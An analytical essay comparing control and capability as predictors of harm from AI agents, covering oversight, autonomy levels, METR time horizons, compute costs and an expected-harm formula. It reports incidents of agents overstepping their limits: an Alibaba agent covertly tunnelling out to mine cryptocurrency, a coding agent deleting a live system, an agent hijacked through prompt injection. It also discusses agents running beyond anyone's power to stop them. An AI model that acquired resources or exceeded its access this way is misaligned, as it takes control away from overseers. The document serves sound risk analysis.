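# Does control or capability better predict harm from an AI agent?

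## AI agents and what it means to control one

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a human approving every step. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a web browser, an email account, a payment service or a program that runs code. Most current agents rely on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) describe how the model takes an instruction in plain language, reasons about the task, plans a series of actions, and uses tools to carry them out. A chatbot counts as an agent once it can also take actions such as looking up an order or sending a message.

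Suppose a tenant looking for a flat gives an AI agent a budget, a district and access to an email account. The agent searches the listing sites, drops the flats that cost too much, emails the landlords of the rest, reads their replies and puts three viewings in the tenant's calendar. The tenant set the goal and sees the result, but did not approve each search or email. The word "agent" has its everyday meaning here. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an AI agent to an estate agent who lets a landlord's property or a lawyer who represents a client, because each acts on someone else's behalf with authority that person has delegated. An AI agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task.

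Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, and they quote two leading developers to show how definitions vary. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, defines an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

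All of these definitions include some independence from the operator, and Anthropic's even gives the model control over how it does a task. An operator who uses an agent therefore gives up some control from the start. Agents differ in how much control the operator gives up and whether the operator could take it back.

### Two agents and a question

Suppose a criminal runs a highly capable hacking agent. The criminal picks the targets, reads the logs and can shut the agent down at any moment. The agent follows the criminal's instructions to break into hospital networks and lock the patient records until someone pays.

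The second is a customer-service chatbot that a shop set up years ago to answer questions about opening hours and look up orders. The shop has closed, the developer who had the password has left, and the hosting fee still comes out of an account no one checks. The chatbot still answers, but nobody reads what it writes, and nobody who knows about it can log in to turn it off.

Most people would expect far more harm from the hacking agent, which someone controls almost completely, than from the chatbot, which nobody controls. This suggests that an agent's abilities, together with its money, computing power and access, predict harm better than control does, but the example cannot show what control contributes by itself, because the hacking agent is both controlled and capable while the chatbot is neither. An equally skilled hacking agent that nobody could reach would be a harder case. Deciding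 whether control or capability better predicts harm requires a clear idea of each, and control is the less clear of the two.

### What "rogue" means

Writers on AI risk often call agents "rogue", but they use the word for different properties. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) defined a potentially rogue AI by harm, as an autonomous system that "could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful" to much of humanity. The system need not have harmed anyone yet or escaped anyone's control. It can also work for somebody, because Bengio counts a system as autonomous even if it sets its own goals only as steps towards goals that humans gave it. In the simplest route to a rogue AI that he describes, a person with the skill and the means deliberately builds one and asks it to find ways to destroy humanity, so the system would be rogue even though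 it was doing what its builder wanted.

Later papers use "rogue" more to mean outside human control. Marino and Juels use it for AI that "has escaped human control" and is pursuing its own goals, which they call only "potentially harmful". They cite Bengio's essay for this, although his formal definition does not mention escape. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also describes rogue AI as AI outside human control, and singles it out because deterrence works on an adversary that weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and an uncontrolled AI may do neither.

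A third usage applies to single acts. In *Sapien* (2026), a rogue action is a tool call that diverges from what the user intended. An attacker can cause one through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page, email or calendar invitation that the agent will read. Rogue actions also occur without an attacker. In one case, an agent searching the web got a "not found" message, then collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

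These definitions classify the two example agents differently. If the hacking agent is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, it is potentially rogue by Bengio's definition, but not by Marino and Juels's, because its operator firmly controls it. Its break-ins are not rogue actions either, since the user intended each one. The chatbot is too weak to be rogue in Bengio's sense. It is beyond anyone's control, but it hardly fits the escape definition because it has not escaped from anything and is not pursuing a goal.

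Definitions of the related term "loss of control" differ on whose control counts. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, quote two other definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asks whether the human operator can still prevent or constrain unintended outcomes. The International AI Safety Report's test is whether AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

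The difference matters if, for example, the criminal's agent runs on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can no longer steer the agent, so this is a loss of control under a literal reading of the first definition. Under the other two, the criminal has control. Bollinger and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding malicious use from their study. When a human directs an AI system to cause harm, they treat the human as the threat and the system as a tool.

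They also treat loss of control as a matter of degree and describe a scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with three bands: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. An event's band depends on how severe the damage is and how hard it is to contain. Such a scale may well help people plan a response, but it can't show whether a lack of control predicts harm, because the amount of harm is already part of the measurement.

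### Four parts of control

An agent's control status is whether, and to what extent, anyone owns it, directs it, watches it and can stop it. It can be described without reference to harm. The flat-hunting agent meets all four conditions, with the tenant or the company that supplies the agent filling each role. An agent can lack any one of the four and still meet the others.

**Ownership** means that some person or organisation is responsible for the agent. If a firm dissolves and leaves an invoicing agent running, a former employee might still give the agent its tasks, read its logs daily and have the password to shut it down. The agent would then have no clear owner, though it would be under control in every other respect.

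**Direction** means that what the agent does follows from what somebody wants it to do. Marino and Juels report that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba discovered that an agent under development had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, although no human had instructed it to. The researchers lacked direction over the agent, even though it had an owner, they noticed the mining, and they could presumably switch it off.

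Direction also comes in kinds. Uuk and colleagues borrow a list of four from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy:

- Explicit control: the system follows orders to the letter.
- Implicit control: it applies common sense to the orders.
- Intention-based control: it works from a model of what the human wants.
- Delegated control: it acts on what it believes humans would approve of, without waiting for a command.

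Literal obedience is unsafe because a carelessly worded order can have results that nobody wanted. It is also sometimes impossible, since no system can obey the order "disobey me". Giving a system more room to interpret orders reduces these problems but makes its behaviour harder to predict, and so harder to control.

Bollinger and colleagues find that human oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions without meaning to. A company whose bookkeeping agent has made no visible error for a year may stop reading its reports. The company still owns the agent, sets its tasks and could switch it off immediately, but it would not know when to do so.

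**The power to stop** an agent can be missing even when the operator sees everything it does. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, with no central authority, and a smart contract is a program that lives on one. Usually, not even its creator can change a smart contract after launch. Developers can now run agents on such decentralised networks too. Someone who launches one may own it, set its task and follow its payments on a public ledger, yet be unable to shut it down. Marino and Juels warn that if the agent also operates under a pseudonym, outsiders may have no way to identify or disable it.

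### Nominal and effective control

A person or organization can have nominal control of an AI agent, through ownership or formal authority, without having effective control, which is the practical power to notice what the agent does and to correct or stop it in time.

An incident at Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing company, shows the gap. Bollinger and colleagues recount that in December 2025 one of the company's coding agents was given a routine bug-fixing task and deleted and rebuilt the live system, which took the service down for 13 hours. The agent had an owner and an authorised task, and Bollinger and colleagues note that the system was working as designed, but nobody stopped the deletion in time.

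An operator may have very little time to stop an AI agent from causing harm. Marino and Juels describe a cryptocurrency agent, Lobstar Wilde, that was meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Unlike many mistaken bank payments, a blockchain transfer can't be reversed, so an off switch would have helped the operator only before the transfer went through.

What does a person need in order to have effective control? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out conditions for oversight of AI systems, and three of them describe practical power:

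- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or at least change its effects. A mere observer cannot. Neither can someone with a broken stop button, or someone whose objections the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the system and the risk to see when to act and what to do. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide to act and then follow through. Overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, and then this condition fails even if the other two hold.

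The operator of the bookkeeping agent can stop it but doesn't monitor what it does, so they have causal power without epistemic access. The owner of the unstoppable blockchain agent can see what it is doing but has no way to intervene. Both have nominal control, so a register of who owns which agent would not distinguish them from an operator who pays attention and has a working switch.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish monitoring a system from intervening in it. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. They also note that oversight works at different speeds. A radiologist can correct one AI-written report before it affects the patient, while a system designer who tracks errors across many patients and retrains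 the system works more slowly and protects later patients. An operator may be good at this slower oversight but unable to catch a single bad action as it happens.

Gaube and colleagues assess the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That makes sense for people who design oversight, but it can't be used to test whether control predicts harm, because effective control would then go with less harm by definition. The narrower meaning of control, the power to notice a problem and stop the agent in time, leaves open whether control reduces harm, because a person can have that power and not use it, or use it badly.

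### The OECD's levels of autonomy

*The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI systems* (OECD, 2022) provides a scale that governments and companies can use to grade human involvement. One of its criteria is "action autonomy", the degree to which a system can act without human involvement. This criterion has four levels, taken from a typology that originated in aviation. The right-hand column below applies them to the flat-hunting agent.

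| Level of action autonomy | What the system may do | The flat-hunting agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Recommend only; the human decides whether to act | Lists suitable flats, and the tenant writes to the landlords |
| Low | Act if the human agrees | Drafts each email and sends it once the tenant approves |
| Medium | Act unless the human vetoes | Announces each email and sends it after an hour unless the tenant objects |
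| High | Act without human involvement | Writes to landlords and books viewings by itself |

An OECD working paper from February 2026 uses the same four levels in its discussion of AI agents, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land.

The scale measures whether a human decision comes between the system's output and the action, and what happens if the human does nothing. It covers part of direction and part of the power to stop, but not ownership or the power to halt or undo an action already under way. It also does not measure how carefully the human decides. A tenant who approves forty emails without reading them has only nominal control, but the agent remains at the low level.

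The scale also does not measure ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a capable agent can act with a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. A system with little ability can also be autonomous. The OECD working paper gives the example of a thermostat, which operates without human involvement but cannot reason about goals.

The OECD does not present action autonomy as a measure of danger. Its framework has separate entries for who is affected, whether a disruption would hit essential services, and how widely the system is deployed. The worked example in an OECD (2022) slide presentation is a credit-scoring system with medium autonomy. What is at stake is recorded mainly in other entries, which show that the system affects people's access to financial services and that they cannot opt out. The two agents from the start of the section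 are a clearer example. The criminal could run the hacking agent at the low autonomy level by approving every intrusion by hand, while the forgotten chatbot is at the high level because no human takes part in anything it does.

### What the controller wants

Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition for effective oversight, which they call fitting intentions, is that the overseer must want to reduce the risk. The criminal with the hacking agent meets the other three conditions, since the criminal can redirect or stop the agent, knows what it is doing, and pays attention. They hold that meeting those three is enough to make the criminal morally responsible for what follows, but that oversight is not effective without fitting intentions.

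The ordinary word "control" contains no such condition, and neither does "alignment", a term people often use alongside it. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. They distinguish this from control, since sufficient safety measures might control even an unaligned system. The hacking agent may be both perfectly aligned to the criminal and perfectly controlled, which makes the hospitals no safer. If an agent is under effective control, somebody can make it do what they want, or stop it when it does something else. Whether they want something harmful is a separate fact about the controller.

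## Capability, money, compute and reach

An agent's means are what it has to work with, whoever controls it and whatever that person wants. They consist of its capability (what it has the skill to do), its resources (the money and computing power it can use) and its reach (the systems, accounts and people it can affect, with or without permission). These tend to go together, because a company will often give its best model a generous budget and wide access, but an agent can have any one without the others.

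An expert hacking model kept on a single computer with no network connection and no budget has capability and little else. A simple payment bot may hold a million dollars but be able to send it only to one approved supplier, so it has money without skill or reach. An archive may run ten thousand copies of a weak agent on a disconnected cluster to sort scanned letters, so the agent has plenty of computing power but no money and nobody to affect. A clumsy scheduling agent in a hospital may run on one cheap server with no money to spend, yet have permission to change every patient's record.

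These descriptions cover only what each agent holds now. The hacking model might find a flaw in the software that isolates it, or persuade a technician to connect it to the internet. The archive's cluster could mine cryptocurrency, as Alibaba's agent did, but the archive's agent can barely sort letters and is unlikely to arrange this. An investigator can check what an agent holds now from bank balances and lists of permissions, but has to forecast what it could acquire. That forecast depends largely on capability, because an agent needs skill to earn money, rent computers or break into accounts.

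### Capability and the time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's capability by the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, and measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in expert time, that the agent is expected to complete half the time.

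To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task.

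Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new set because its earlier one gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

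A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating it were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

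The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The newest tasks may be more prone to such errors because most of their human times are estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

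Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though the newest models came closer to METR's standard than those of a year before. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap in ordinary office work. Six models were given real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's own data to compare time horizons at an 80% success rate. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than that inside Google.

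How reliable an agent must be to cause harm depends on how the harm comes about. An employer may need an agent to succeed 98% of the time before handing over a task. A thief who can try a thousand accounts may profit if one attempt in a hundred works, so an agent too unreliable for the employer may still be useful to the thief. Repeated attempts on one target help less than one would expect from the 50% figure. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker whose agent keeps failing would therefore do better to move on to another target.

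The time horizon does not measure an agent's money, its access, or its propensity, which is how often it acts harmfully when it has the chance. The isolated hacking model would have the same time horizon if its laboratory connected it to a hospital network.

### Money and the cryptocurrency argument

Evaluators use the term "dangerous capability" for an ability that suggests an AI system could cause great harm. Marino and Juels argue that the mere ability to access cryptocurrency and smart contracts should count as one. Cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services, so they see acquiring it as almost the same as acquiring resources, an ability evaluators already treat as dangerous. An agent with money could also rent computers and run copies of itself. For this reason, some tests of self-replication check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

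Their argument also depends on how blockchains differ from banks. A bank can freeze an account or halt a payment, and it must by law identify its customers. A blockchain has no institution that does this, and its accounts are pseudonymous. A smart contract can also pay out automatically once someone meets its conditions, so strangers can work for an agent without having to trust it or even know that it is an AI.

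The first part of the argument doesn't establish that an agent with access to a wallet can acquire money. A wallet costs nothing to create and starts out empty. To fill it, an agent needs either a donor or the skill to earn, persuade or steal. One agent, Terminal of Truths, received a wallet containing a little-known token called GOAT and promoted the token online, and the value of its holding rose above $1 million. This is evidence that an agent can increase its resources, although the agent began with a gift and could hardly have sold the whole holding at that price.

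The recorded losses fit a more modest claim, that an agent needs no skill to lose the money it controls. An attacker used hidden commands to make an agent called AIxbt send away about $100,000 in cryptocurrency, and another agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent away $450,000 by mistake. In both cases the money came from the agent's own wallet, so the loss could not exceed what the wallet held. Larger harms, such as a fraudulent investment scheme that an agent designs and runs, would take skill as well as a wallet.

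Marino and Juels accept that cryptocurrency is not completely different from banking. Exchanges that convert it into ordinary money often check identities, the issuers of some tokens can freeze them, and investigators can follow payments on the public ledger. Ordinary finance is also opening up to agents, through payment products that let them buy things with money from a customer's bank account, so an agent doesn't need cryptocurrency to have money. Cryptocurrency mainly makes it harder for other people to stop or undo a payment, which reduces their control as much as it adds to the agent's means.

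It seems better, then, to class a wallet as a resource than as a capability, and to record how much it holds and what rules apply to it. Marino and Juels themselves propose spending limits and wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, neither of which would make an agent less skilled. An agent with a $50 limit and one with free use of $5 million both have "access to cryptocurrency", but the possible losses are very different.

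### The cost of running copies

Training a model and running it are separate uses of computing power. Training sets the model's parameters before release. Some laws impose extra duties when training compute passes a threshold, but an agent can't reuse that compute. The computing power available to run the model determines how many copies can work at once and how fast.

With an open-weight model, the developer pays for training and everyone else pays only to run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for $5.57 million, according to *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anyone could then download V3 and run it on a machine with eight AI chips, at a cost of about 800,000 yuan ($115,000) or more.

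Larger models need more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes, all of which must be held in fast memory. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 chips. The technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimates that the hardware would cost about 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver.

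Less hardware can be enough. For aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), a benchmarking team at the research centre imec ran Kimi K3 on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The machine served 16 coding sessions at once, but was roughly eight times slower than the team's baseline, Anthropic's Claude Code. K3 solved 86.4% of the tasks, though some of them may have been in its training data.

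Eight B300 chips cost roughly $550,000, based on the 400,000 yuan that 凤凰网 gives for a B200 chip and the 20% or so that aistack adds for B300 hardware. Spread over an assumed working life of four years, that is $15.70 an hour. Electricity at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour brings the total to about $16.50. A company that rents out such machines also has to pay for the building, cooling, staff and idle hours. If those expenses double the total, renting costs about $33 an hour, or $4 per chip.

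A "copy" can be one session on a shared machine, because all the sessions use the same loaded parameters. At 16 sessions per machine, 100 copies need seven machines. If each copy had to survive the loss of any other machine, the 100 copies would need 100 machines.

The remaining option is to pay a hosting company by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In the aistack test, each session handled about 7.6 tokens a second, so 100 copies would use about 2 billion tokens in a month. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, and the cheapest of 26 providers charged $9 in October, according to the price comparison *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Real bills may be higher, since providers also charge for the text that agents read. In *How much do tokens really cost?*, Wickham (2026) shows a conversation that had cost $0.94 at 34,000 tokens, or about $28 per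 million.

| How 100 copies of Kimi K3 run | Machines | Approximate cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing machines the operator owns | 7 | $83,000, of which about $79,000 is one month's share of the $3.9 million that the chips cost |
| Sharing rented machines | 7 | $166,000 |
| One copy on each rented machine | 100 | $2.4 million |
| Through a hosting company, at $9 to $28 per million tokens | None | $18,000 to $55,000 |

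These are estimates for one large model on lightly loaded machines. The cost per token falls steeply when a machine handles many requests at once. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of self-hosting open-weight models on fully used rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. A smaller model would also be cheaper, but less capable. The one aistack fitted on a single chip solved only about a third of its tasks.

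The sums are small for a company or a well-funded criminal group. The tokens that Lobstar Wilde accidentally gave away would have paid for 100 copies on shared rented machines for more than two and a half months, if it could have sold them at full value. The cheapest option leaves the most control with the hosting company, which can close the account and stop all the copies at once. To avoid this, an agent would have to pay several times more and find someone willing to rent machines to it.

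More copies let an agent attempt more tasks, but not necessarily harder ones. A hundred copies of a weak hacking agent could send a hundred times as many fraudulent emails but might still be unable to break into a single well-defended bank. METR makes a related point about its own measure, which treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task.

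### Reach and permissions

Computer systems use permissions to limit what each account can do. Read access to a database lets an account view the records, and write access lets it change them. Other permissions let an account delete files, send messages, make payments or grant permissions to other accounts. An agent normally acts through an account that its operator has set up, and has that account's permissions.

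Suppose the hospital also asks its scheduling agent to copy drug doses from an old records system into a new one. The agent mistakes micrograms for milligrams, so each affected dose is a thousand times too high. It can repeat the mistake in thousands of records before a nurse notices the first one. An agent with write access can cause this harm just by doing the task badly, even if it has no skill or harmful goal.

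A much more capable agent outside the hospital would have to find a weakness in the network, get in, obtain an account with write access and avoid detection while it worked. If it had an even chance at each step, it would succeed about 6% of the time. The scheduling agent skips these steps because the hospital gave it an account. Access also matters at a bank, where an agent that can only read balances might leak private information, but one that can write to the payment system could empty accounts through a simple error.

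The Amazon coding agent that deleted a live system did its damage in a similar way to the hypothetical hospital case. Deleting a system takes little skill once an account has permission. In the AIxbt theft, a skilled attacker used the agent's access, so a test of the agent's own abilities would have missed much of the risk.

Capability still matters among agents that have the same access. A more capable agent would probably make fewer unit errors, and so be safer in the hospital as long as nobody wanted to cause harm. If somebody did, or if the agent pursued a harmful goal, its skill would make things worse, because it might know which records to change and how to hide the changes.

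An agent's reach can extend well beyond its formal permissions. The flat-hunting agent has permission to use only the tenant's email account. But many websites let people reset a forgotten password by email, so the agent could also get into the tenant's shopping accounts and perhaps their bank account. It can also email anyone whose address it has and ask them to do things it cannot do itself. An operator who gives an agent an inbox to arrange viewings may not realise that it can do all this.

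The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. The tenant could create a separate email address for the flat search. The hospital could let its agent propose dose changes for a pharmacist to approve. Requiring approval also changes the agent's control status, because it puts a human decision between the agent's output and the patient.

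### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is roughly its ability to change the world. They trace human power to tools rather than to raw intelligence. A crane operator of ordinary strength can lift more than any weightlifter, but loses that power after leaving the cab. An agent's capability, resources and reach together come close to what they mean by power.

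The distinction is a reason not to predict harm from capability alone. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society, and say the risks arise when people deploy AI. Somebody has to connect a model to a hospital's records before it can alter them, and that person can refuse or limit the connection. Narayanan and Kapoor include least privilege among the ways to control AI, along with monitoring, auditing and fail-safes.

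The argument is strongest when people decide which tools an agent gets, and weaker when the agent can get tools for itself. Alibaba's agent, for example, opened its own covert network tunnels and used them for mining. An agent that can find software flaws, earn money or persuade people can turn some of its capability into power even if nobody deploys it more widely. How much power it gains depends on its skill and the barriers it faces. A list of permissions is therefore a fairly good guide to the power of a weak agent, but a less reliable one for a strong agent.

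## How a property of an agent can predict harm

A property of an agent predicts harm if someone who knows it can estimate the harm better than someone who doesn't. The property need not cause the harm. For example, the size of an agent's hosting bill may predict harm because more capable models usually cost more to run.

Control status and means can both predict harm, and they do it by different routes, which a short formula separates.

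### Chance, damage and time

expected harm = p × d × t

Here p is the chance that an agent starts a harmful course of action within some period, such as a year. The variable d is the damage it then does per hour, and t is the number of hours until someone or something stops it.

Suppose an invoicing agent has a 2% chance each year of starting to pay false invoices. It would pay out $3,000 an hour, and staff would need ten hours to notice and stop it. The expected harm is 0.02 × $3,000 × 10, or $600 a year. Doubling any of the three terms doubles the expected harm, and reducing any of them to zero removes it.

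Banks estimate loan losses in a similar way, by multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money the action could reach. Time enters their formula through severity, which is lower if someone detects the action in time and can repair the damage.

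The chance of harm grows with the number of steps in a task. If each step carries a small chance h of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. When h is 0.1%, an agent has a 1% chance of at least one harmful action over 10 steps and a 9.5% chance over 100. An operator can therefore lower the chance of harm just by giving an agent shorter tasks.

The time t has several parts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks an intervention into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, and intervening. These steps can overlap, and an automatic limit can act before anyone understands what is wrong. But if a person has to recognise the problem first, a working off switch has no effect until they do.

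A few minutes can matter a lot when d is large. In 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). If the losses grew steadily, at about $10 million a minute, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The software was an ordinary trading program that Knight owned and ran. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked.

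An available stop shortens t only if someone uses it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 publicly reported incidents of harm or near harm from AI systems, about a tenth of which involved agents. In 972 of the incidents, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. In 340 of those cases, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the necessary technology or legal authority was missing. The 80% is probably too high for AI failures in general, because a failure that someone stops early and quietly is less likely to reach a public database.

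The formula needs adjusting for harm that does not arrive at a steady rate. An irreversible payment does all its damage at once, so d × t becomes a single loss, and stopping the agent afterwards prevents none of it. Damage can also accelerate, for instance if an agent copies itself. If an agent does $1,000 of damage in its first hour and the hourly damage doubles each hour, the total is $31,000 after five hours and over $1 million after ten. Stopping the agent after five hours instead of ten would avoid 97% of the damage.

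### Which terms means and control affect

An agent's means mainly raise d. An agent with write access to a million records can damage more of them in an hour than one with access to a hundred, and ten copies can damage them ten times as fast. Means can also affect the other terms. Skill makes accidents less likely, but it also makes an agent more useful to criminals, and an agent that holds money attracts thieves, so p could rise or fall. A skilled agent may also be able to hide what it is doing, which lengthens t.

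Control mainly shortens t. An operator who reads the logs and has a working switch can end a harmful run in minutes, while a forgotten agent may continue until its hosting account runs out of money. Control also affects p, but whether it raises or lowers p depends on the controller. A careful operator lowers it by setting narrow tasks and checking plans before the agent acts. The criminal with the hacking agent raises it almost to certainty by giving the agent a harmful task.

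The criminal's off switch does not shorten t either, because the criminal does not want to use it. How long the attack lasts depends on the hospital's security staff, the police and the company that hosts the agent. The power to stop an agent shortens t only if someone who wants the harm to end has that power, and that person may not be the operator.

### Earlier accounts of threat

Defence analysts have long defined threat as capability times intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces this formula to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Singer was describing how governments see each other. If a government believes that a rival has no weapons, or no wish to use them, it perceives no threat.

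Singer used the formula to discuss Cold War disarmament, and concluded that states should transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations instead of dismantling them. The weapons would have remained as destructive as before, but the UN would have controlled them. So although the formula has no term for control, a change of control could reduce the threat by taking capability away from the state that might use it.

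Intent is too narrow for AI agents, because many of them could do harm by accident. The hospital scheduling agent that mistakes micrograms for milligrams has no harmful intent, and neither does anyone who runs it. Singer's product would be zero, but patients would still get the wrong doses. So p covers every way a harmful course of action can start, including mistakes, hijacking by an attacker, misuse by the operator and the agent's own harmful goals.

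Singer's formula also leaves out anyone who might step in. The sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson included such a person in routine activity theory, which they proposed in 1979 to explain crimes such as burglary and robbery. They argued that such a crime happens only when a motivated offender encounters a suitable target with no capable guardian present.

They used the theory to explain why crime in the United States rose after the Second World War even as many living conditions improved. More people spent the day away from home, which left houses unguarded, and valuable goods became easier to carry. So crime could rise even if no more people were inclined to commit it. Similarly, harm from AI agents could grow if operators gave them more access or watched them less, even if the agents misbehaved no more often.

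A guardian in this theory is usually someone who protects the target, such as a neighbour or a shopkeeper, rather than someone who controls the offender. The hospital's security staff are its guardians against the hacking agent.

Routine activity theory does not assign numbers to its conditions, but it resembles multiplication because the absence of one condition cancels the others. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI models with a score that multiplies motive, capability and evasion of monitoring.

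One AI developer also includes time in its formula for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the formula as frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability), with higher scores for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. Because the formula adds duration to speed of onset, doubling the duration does not double the risk, whereas it would in p × d × t. The evaluation criticises the developer for not making clear how it arrives at the scores.

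### An invented population of 10,000 agents

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine across many agents. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, each either controlled or uncontrolled, and either weak or strong in means. The table gives each group's yearly chance of a serious incident and the loss when one happens. The loss is d × t. A strong agent does $500,000 of damage an hour and a weak one does $5,000, in both cases for ten hours.

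| Group | Agents | Yearly chance of serious harm | Loss per incident | Expected yearly loss per agent | Expected yearly loss for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, weak | 8,910 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 | $445,500 |
| Controlled, strong | 990 | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 | $49.5 million |
| Uncontrolled, weak | 95 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 | $47,500 |
| Uncontrolled, strong | 5 | 20% | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |

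Expected losses come to about $55 million a year. Controlled agents cause about 91% of them, but they make up 99% of the population and would cause 99% of the losses if control made no difference. An uncontrolled agent causes an average of about $50,500 in losses a year, about ten times the $5,000 average for a controlled agent.

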